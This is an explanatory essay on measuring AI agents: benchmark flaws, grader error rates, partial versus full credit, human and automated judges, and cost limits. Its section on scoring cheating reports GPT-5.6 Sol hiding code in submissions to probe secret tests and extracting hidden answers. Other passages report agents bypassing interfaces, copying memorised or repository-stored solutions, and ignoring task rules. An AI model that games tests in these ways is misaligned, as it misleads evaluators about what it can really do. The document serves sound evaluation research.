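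*OSWorld 2.0* describes a cautious way to use a model as a judge. The model answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist instead of giving an overall grade. Before accepting a prompt for the judge, the developers tested it on examples they had already labelled, including wrong results that closely resembled right ones. The judge's verdicts make up 11.53% of the total score, and at most half of the score on any one task.

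Anyone who reports a score should also name the judge. The OSWorld 2.0 team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which was also one of the models under test. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark with a different model, qwen3.7-plus, as agent, judge and simulated user. A model that judges its own work may miss the mistakes it made. Programs decide most of the OSWorld 2.0 score, which limits how much a poor judge could distort it, but a benchmark that relied entirely on a model judge would have no such limit.

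### Ten benchmarks measured against the checklist

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. A companion page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives each benchmark's score on each part of the checklist. The figures below are the percentages of applicable items each benchmark satisfied.

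| Benchmark | Main kind of grader | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Quality measure | 90 | 100 | 92 |
| Cybench | Answer matching | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA | Answer matching | 60 | 100 | 54 |
| tau-bench | Substring and state matching | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| OSWorld | State matching | 80 | 67 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | End-to-end tests | 80 | 50 | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unit tests | 100 | 50 | 31 |
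| BIRD | Unit tests | 60 | 50 | 46 |
| WebArena | String and state matching, language model | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Fuzz tests | 80 | 0 | 54 |

These percentages count precautions, so they don't measure how far a benchmark's results are from the truth. One missing precaution can matter more than several others. Tau-bench satisfied every item on task validity, yet an agent that knows nothing about airline tickets can pass 38% of its airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues call this fault a failure of task validity in their introduction but list it under outcome validity in their results. Both descriptions are defensible, and in either case the grader should also check that the agent told the customer why the change was impossible.

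The sample consisted of popular benchmarks chosen to cover a range of abilities, so seven in ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Developers may have fixed some of the faults since 2025. The assessment still shows that wide use had not been enough to expose these faults or get them fixed.

### How grading errors change a score

Three quantities determine how far grading errors move a score. Let p be the share of attempts that really succeed, m the share of those successes that the grader misses, and f the share of real failures that it passes. The reported score is then

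score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of successes and wrongly passes 20% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, 30 succeed and the grader passes 27 of them. The other 70 fail and the grader passes 14 of those. The reported score is 41%, and about a third of the passes are false.

With the same grader, other agents would fare differently:

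| True success rate | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 90% |

The grader overrates weak agents, because they produce many failures that it can wrongly pass, and underrates strong ones, because they produce many successes that it can wrongly fail. If f is the share of failures it passes and m is the share of successes it fails, the errors cancel at a true success rate of f/(m + f), which is two thirds here, and the score happens to be right. The grader also makes agents look more alike. The second and fourth agents truly differ by 60 points, but their scores differ by only 42.

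An evaluator who knows m and f can work backwards:

p = (score − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the first example this gives (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 30%. But m and f depend on the agent as well as the grader. On tau-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks without succeeding at any, so its f is 38%. f would be lower for an agent that tries to serve the customer and makes the wrong change. Error rates measured on one agent may therefore give the wrong correction for another, especially if one of them looks for loopholes.

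### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Missed successes matter more as agents improve, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created this benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers screen each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, then keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faulty problems had survived the screening.

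The auditors examined 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault that they found. At least 59.4% of these problems, or 82, had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One problem asked for a change to how a tool draws diagrams, and the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that used another name would fail.
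- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One problem came from a change that had fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covered one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The figure of 59.4% covers only the audited problems, which the auditors chose from those a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so there was little room left for real progress to raise it.

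Models could still pass some of the faulty problems if their training data included the solutions. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software, so the test measured memory. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. Each reproduced the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some of them.

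OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of these tasks as possibly faulty. Researchers working with AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which could be too low because the closer reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

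A task labeled "broken" may make scores too low or too high. Overly strict tests and missing instructions fail good solutions, while tests that check too little pass incomplete ones. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the researchers and agents did so in 4.1%.

The top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Its pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 were sound, depending on which review one accepts. Weak tests and memory could each explain some of the passes on broken tasks, and copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

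### Full credit and partial credit

Even an error-free grader has to turn what it finds into a score. Under full credit, also called binary scoring, an attempt counts only if everything is right. Partial credit gives the agent a share of the marks for the parts it got right.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports both. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person about 1.6 hours at the median. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, collecting receipts from email and a bank site, and responding to a message that arrives while it works. The grader checks an average of 27.25 points in the final state of each task. The best results for three models were as follows:

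| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 earns slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but completes far fewer tasks. The two measures can differ this much because a single error is enough to fail a task. If an agent had a 97% chance of earning each of 27 points independently, its partial credit would average 97%, but it would complete only 44% of tasks. Real errors aren't independent, but an agent still has many chances to make one in a long task. The gap also appears on the shorter tasks in OpenComputer, which have about seven checks each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of these tasks and earned 88.4% partial credit.

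Giving credit only for complete success suits judging whether an agent can take over a task, since an expense claim with the wrong amount is of little use to the employee who has to correct and resubmit it. Partial credit is better for tracking progress on tasks that agents rarely finish, because it separates an agent that almost succeeds from one that does nothing. But a partial score depends on how the developers divide the task, and an agent can collect points for easy early steps. The OSWorld 2.0 developers had annotators check that the points represented real progress and that their weights were balanced.

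Confusing partial credit with full completion can make progress look much larger than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a partial-credit score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Comparing that with the 20.6% of tasks that Opus 4.8 completed would wrongly suggest that agents had more than tripled the number of tasks they could finish. Astra's score also comes from a later release of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. The closest earlier figure is Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8%, but it covers a different set of tasks. It is fairer to compare Astra with the other models that OpenAI lists for the same subset and measure, Claude Opus 5 (70.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%).

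A reader also can't work out from Astra's 72.6% average how many tasks it finished. An agent could get that score by completing almost three quarters of the tasks and scoring nothing on the rest, or by getting most of the way through every task and finishing none.

### Deciding in advance how to score cheating

An agent may reach the right final state by a route that the evaluator didn't intend. OSWorld 2.0 examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to show. Someone who only wants an expense claim filed may not mind if the agent bypasses the interface, as long as it stays within its permissions. But if the test is meant to show that agents can operate desktop software as people do, a run that bypasses the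 interface doesn't show that.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

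The same runs gave three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the first figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, an older model, and that the last amounts to nearly seven working weeks.

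Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which measures what the model achieves within the rules. This may understate its ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model obtains passes, including passes for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

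METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A rule fixed in advance stops an evaluator from choosing, after seeing the results, whether to make the model look ordinary or extraordinary, though it would not have made the figures more precise. The rule must also cover how the evaluator will detect cheating, since undetected cheating counts as success under any rule. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often models cheat, so the agent should also receive the rule in writing. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

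A forecaster who writes a question about time horizons needs the same rule for scoring cheating. The question "Will METR estimate a 50% time horizon above 50 hours?" would have resolved no if cheating counted as failure, and yes under either of the other two ways of scoring it.

### Checks to run before release

A few trial runs would have revealed many of the faults above. It makes sense to start with the runs that take the least effort, because every repair to the grader means repeating the later checks.

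1. **Run a reference solution.** A solution that the developers know to be correct should pass every time. If it fails, the task may be impossible, the stored answer may be wrong or the grader may be too strict. A second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, can expose tests that require a particular function name. For OSWorld 2.0, two people independently completed every task.
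2. **Run an agent that does nothing.** It should fail every task. On tau-bench, this check would have exposed the fault in the impossible airline tasks at almost no cost. If developers can't remove such passes, they should report the do-nothing score beside every other score.
3. **Run an agent that lists every answer it can find.** It should fail too. The same trial can include attempts to read the stored answers or overwrite the tests, which would have exposed the fault in SWE-Lancer.
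4. **Run several real agents and read both passes and failures.** Surprising patterns are a good place to start. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found the fault with CVE-Bench's forbidden server because agents passed that check every time.

After looking at the surprising cases, the evaluator should also read a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures, which together give an estimate of the true success rate:

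true success rate = score × (share of passes that are real) + (1 − score) × (share of failures that were really successes)

In the earlier example with a score of 41%, a large enough sample would show that about 66% of the passes were real and about 5% of the failures were really successes. The formula then gives 27% plus 3%, which recovers the true rate of 30%. Samples of 50 would give only a rough estimate. Even if all 50 passes in a sample were real, up to about 6% of all passes could still be false.

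Checking only the solutions a program rejects, or only those it accepts, gives a lopsided picture of its errors. The audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that a strong model often failed, so it was good at finding correct solutions that the tests had rejected. It could reveal much less about wrong solutions that the tests had accepted on the other 362 problems.

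## Judging work that no program can check

A program can check that a floor plan file opens and that its measurements add up, but it can't determine whether a client would pay for the plan. For designs, reports and research papers, evaluators usually have to ask people to judge the work. Their judgments depend on what they compare the work with, what they are asked, how much they know about the field, and whether they know an agent did the work.

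### Setting up the judgment

An evaluator can give designers a shared standard for judging an agent's logo by asking whether it is at least as good as one a client bought from a human designer for the same brief. If asked only whether the logo is good, each designer will apply their own standard. However, a weak human logo will make the agent look better than it is.

The question should also match the decision that depends on the answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports tests of models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, none of which met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Whether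 a model meets that standard matters more to a manager who wants to hand over the work, since 65% is only partial credit.

Using several judges makes it less likely that one person's mistake decides the verdict, which matters most when real successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds on 2.5% of projects, and each judge wrongly passes 5% of the failures and wrongly fails 5% of the successes. A single judge would pass about 7% of the projects, nearly three times the true success rate. If three judges vote and make their mistakes independently, the majority would pass only about 3%. Voting doesn't help with mistakes that all three share, such as trusting an attractive picture of a room without opening the 3D model it is supposed to show.

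### How the Remote Labor Index reaches a verdict

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index*, which relies entirely on human judges for its official scores. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects, including some from outside Upwork, and kept 240 after review. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were much higher, at about 29 hours and $600, because a few projects were very large.

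Because the work had to be judged, Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects whose quality shows only later, such as search-engine optimisation, and anything their web-based viewer couldn't display, such as desktop applications.

A judge reads the brief, looks at the professional's deliverable, examines the agent's, and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
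2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work meets the second description and is also better overall than the professional's.

Three judges assess each project independently and explain their verdicts in writing, and the majority decides. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict.

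The wording combines two tests that can give different results. A client might accept a logo that is slightly worse than the professional's, and neither of the first two verdicts quite describes that case. The training for judges addresses part of this problem by requiring them to excuse small flaws or a missing minor component in the agent's work when the professional's work has similar faults.

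Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed list of criteria for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they chose an overall verdict instead. Such a verdict is harder for readers to check than a list of criteria, which makes the written explanations important.

Judges took 11.4 minutes on average, with a suggested maximum of 20, and could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. That was often enough time to judge the first agents, some of which delivered corrupted files or an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Work of nearly professional quality will take longer to judge. The judges knew which deliverable was the professional's, and their training described common faults in AI work. This helps them notice such faults but may make them stricter with the agent.

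### What 94% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation rate. This is little evidence that judges can recognise acceptable work, because almost all the work failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, nearly always because both had failed the project.

The developers' own checks are more useful. The developers re-examined every deliverable that the judges had passed, which guards against undeserved passes. Two of them also rechecked a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no deliverable that the judges had wrongly failed. However, 50 comparisons are too few to rule out a wrongful failure rate as high as 5.8%. Because the judges failed so many deliverables, that rate would mean that an agent with a reported score of 2.5% had really succeeded on about 8% of projects.

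A second measure distinguishes between agents that fail nearly everything. Judges look at two agents' work on the same project and say which is closer to acceptable or, if both are acceptable, which is better. The developers turn these choices into an Elo score, a rating system best known from chess. The human professionals' score is fixed at 1,000, and a 400-point gap means the higher-rated side has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. In the first results, the agent Manus scored 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, so Manus should win about 64% of comparisons between them. Judges agreed on 56.9% of these comparisons, while random choices among the three possible answers would have matched 33% of the time, which makes this better evidence of shared judgment than the 94.4%.

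### The results from 2.5% to 15.8%

The best score was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By late July 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page included the following results. The project counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, first version tested | 2.5% | 6 |
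| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for these rates. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of roughly 12% to 21%. The early differences are too small to mean much, since Opus 4.6 led the first version of Manus by only four projects.

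News reports also gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had tested the model on only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to it. That score corresponds to 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, which suggests that the evaluators tested the remaining projects and that Fable 5 completed three of them.

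The benchmark's developers treat 15.8% as the current result, and the Center for AI Safety repeated it on 29 July in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). Summaries elsewhere can be out of date. A November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page gives no newer score and still describes results as in the low single digits. The developers' leaderboards are therefore a better source for the latest figure.

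Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three newest models ran with better scaffolds and looser limits than the first agents. A second agent also criticised each deliverable, and the working agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is fairer because both had this set-up and the same budget for each project.

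The Center for AI Safety also tried to summarise the results as a time horizon. The method assumes agents fail more often on work that takes people longer, but on these projects their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Current models finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizons would therefore be a poor guide to which freelance projects an agent can complete.

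### When a language model replaces the judges

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index. A strong AI agent opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The developers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of work by four earlier models, in line with the human rate of 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

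| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but it made GPT-5.5 look almost three times as successful as it was. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to discover this. Current agents are weak at operating 3D software, so an AI judge may miss a fault for the same reason that the AI worker made it.

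A high rate of agreement can hide an error of this size. If the automated judge had passed every GPT-5.5 project that people passed, it would have agreed with them on about 88% of the projects and still nearly tripled the model's score. An evaluator who wants to replace human judges needs to compare the two pass rates as well as the share of matching verdicts, and to repeat the comparison for each new generation of models.

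In GDPval, industry experts compare an agent's work with a professional's, and the usual headline figure is the share of tasks on which the agent wins or ties. GDPval-AA uses a language model as the grader instead, which makes it practical to test every new model, but its scores no longer reflect the judgment of experts in the field. If the grader compares agents only with one another, the scores also don't measure how often an agent matches a professional.

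OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval. According to the Center for AI Safety, the grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI didn't consider it a full substitute for them. Although the gap seems small, the grader's errors could still favour agents, and the gap may be different for GDPval-AA, which uses another grader. Anyone who claims that an agent "matches professionals on GDPval" should therefore state who or what made the comparison. Evidence from the Remote Labor Index suggests that automated grades are safer for ranking models than for estimating how much work a client would accept.

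### Authors grade an agent's attempt at their question

Judging research takes more expertise than judging a logo, and few people know a new research question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used graders who had just spent months on the same question, a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then graded the attempt as if reviewing it for a conference.

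One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. The other required a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Neither question included hints about promising approaches. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for its own use and additional credit for graphics processors. Since the original papers weren't public, the agent couldn't have looked up or memorised their findings.

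The authors gave these scores:

| | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the research that followed was poor. For the detector, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

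From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgment of the standard.** The agents dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as findings.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** When AI reviewers objected to the research design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats.
- **Too little backtracking.** Neither agent started again. In the detector run, the agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours but spent the remaining days on a paper about why they failed.
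- **Poor awareness of resources.** The agents misjudged how much they could do in the time and left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- **Drifting from instructions.** The agents ignored rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To check whether the model or scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent did better at finding a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small, it made no new contribution, and its paper had badly formatted figures. The researchers drew these conclusions themselves and report no score from the original authors, so the repeat is stronger evidence for their account of how agents fail than for the grades.

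The reviewers could have been biased, because they knew an agent had written the papers and had already chosen their own way to answer the question. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, remarked in a side note that it "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put this in a review. He was evidently comparing the agent's approach with his own, though this may not have affected his score. The reviewers also co-wrote the evaluation, and each paper received only one written review, so the results don't measure how closely independent experts would agree.

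Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but reply that both papers were unambiguously poor. They released the reviews and invite other experts to judge the agent's work on personality traits, which they could publish because the original paper is now public. Some of the faults don't depend on taste, since anyone can count the pages or see that a few failed attempts don't prove a method impossible. AI reviewers that saw only the finished paper also raised many of the same criticisms, but this is weaker support. Both papers were bad, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

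Knowing the origin of papers this weak probably made little difference to the verdict, but it could decide the result for a borderline paper. In that case, an evaluator could ask outside experts to grade the agent's paper alongside human attempts at the same question, without telling them which is which. Blinding matters less if the claim is that researchers can delegate a question to an agent, because those researchers will know where the answer came from.

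### Conference peer review

An evaluator can also submit an agent's paper to a conference and have its referees judge it. The referees need not know that an agent wrote it, and they apply the standard that human researchers must meet. But their decisions vary a great deal. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

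These two figures are consistent. Suppose two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers and disagree on 25. About half of those disagreements will be papers that only the first committee accepted, so the second committee rejected 12 or 13 of the first's 25 acceptances. Committees that chose 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37. Peer review therefore gives some information about quality, but one acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good. NeurIPS also doesn't expect referees to verify every line, so an accepted paper may contain errors.

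This variation allows a developer to get a paper accepted by submitting many. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has about an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, provided the decisions are independent. Agents can write papers cheaply, and developers don't have to disclose rejections. An acceptance rate is therefore much more informative than a single acceptance, and the evaluator should announce the number of submissions beforehand.

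Two earlier projects show that a reader needs to know how many papers were submitted, how high the venue's standard was and how much people helped. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at another machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed. The number of attempts is known in this case, but a workshop usually has a lower standard than a main conference. The company Intology reported that the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees, so the acceptance is evidence of what the system and its helpers did together.

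### App-store approval

An app store's decision is easier to observe than a research paper's quality, but the store decides on narrower grounds. Approval doesn't mean that an app works well, since the breathing app was approved with a dead sound switch. An app can also be rejected over a missing form, which reveals just as little about programming skill.

People who cite the approval later may also leave out the conditions of the run. Kirgis and colleagues write that the earlier agent "autonomously built and shipped an iOS app", although people had intervened five times. A specification that uses store approval as its success test should also require a record of who did what, and state whether the agent may correct and resubmit a rejected app.

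### Whether software maintainers would accept the code

In practice, a software project's maintainers decide which proposed code changes, called pull requests (PRs), are acceptable and merge them into the main version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared maintainers' judgment with the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

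METR didn't tell the maintainers where each repair came from. It also had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged, to find out how strict and consistent the maintainers were. They accepted only 68% of these. Without this comparison, readers might have blamed the agents for rejections that good human work would also have received.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's repairs, its adjusted score would be 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

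The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI repairs as often as good human ones and never accept a bad repair. If they accepted some bad ones, the adjusted scores are too high. But maintainers may have approved some of the old human repairs because they recognised them. In that case, 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

The maintainers rejected some repairs for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the reported fault. To test whether strictness about finishing touches explained the gap, METR also counted a repair as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human repairs were at least 80% of the way there, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

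METR assumed that any repair that failed the tests would also have failed review. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such repairs, covering 27 faults. They found a valid repair for only one of the faults, which is surprisingly few given OpenAI's finding that many of the benchmark's hardest problems have unfair tests. Both findings can be true, because an agent's repair may be wrong even when the test is unfair. But 27 faults are too few to establish how often the tests reject good work. METR's results were similar after it corrected for the error rate it had found.

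The study also judged only the agents' first attempts, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't produce acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. It suspects that other benchmarks, including GDPval-AA, also overstate how useful agents are in people's work, but this study didn't test them.

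METR found weaker evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. METR warns that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code, so acceptance in a later year may not mean the same thing.

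## Setting limits on money, time and attempts

METR's maintainers judged only each agent's first attempt at a repair. An agent that could try ten times, or spend ten times as much on one attempt, might have produced more repairs they would merge. Whether an agent can do a task therefore has no single answer until someone sets limits on its money, time and attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of AlphaCode, an early system for programming competitions. The same model solved close to 0% of problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

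### What each kind of limit controls

Evaluators can limit an agent's spending, computation, time or number of attempts. They usually count computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Limit | What it controls | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The bill | Prices differ between providers and change over time. |
| Tokens | How much the model reads or writes | A token costs far more on some models than on others. |
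| Wall-clock time | How long the user waits | Slow servers use up time, while an agent that runs many copies of itself fits more work into each hour. |
| Steps | How often the agent acts | One step may be a mouse click or a program that processes a thousand files. |
| Attempts | How many fresh starts the agent gets | A single attempt may contain many retries. |

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test that gives each model four runs at each unsolved mathematics problem, with up to one million tokens per run. Models with the same token limit can still differ in how much they spend, because their prices differ. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find the causes of events in data, lists the price of a million output tokens as $1.20 for MiniMax M2.7, $25 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $30 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's output could therefore cost 25 times as much as MiniMax M2.7's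 under a token limit, while a money limit would let MiniMax M2.7 write 25 times as much as GPT-5.5.

A company that wants to buy finished work cares about the bill, while a researcher who wants to know how models use a given amount of reasoning may prefer to count tokens. If evaluators record several quantities, readers can apply the limit that matters to them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), for example, reports that runs on its redshift task, in which agents estimate how much the light from distant objects has been stretched, averaged 344 seconds, $0.28, 33 steps and 38 tool calls. An average run would therefore meet a limit of 35 steps but exceed a limit of 35 tool calls, so "at most 35 actions" would be ambiguous.

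### What a success costs

Suppose an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 25% of the time. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.25, a larger cap changes the answer considerably:

| Cap | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | 25% |
| $40 | 2 | 44% |
| $100 | 5 | 76% |
| $200 | 10 | 94% |

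The same agent will probably fail under a $40 cap and almost certainly succeed under a $200 one.

The expected cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $20 and has a 25% chance of success, that is $80. A spending cap doesn't change this figure. With a $100 cap, an agent that stops at its first success spends $61 on average and succeeds 76% of the time, which is also $80 per success.

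Checking attempts can cost more than running them. If a person must spend $30 worth of time checking each attempt, the total cost rises to $50 per attempt and, on average, $200 per success. A $100 cap that includes checking covers only two attempts, so the chance of success falls from 76% to 44%.

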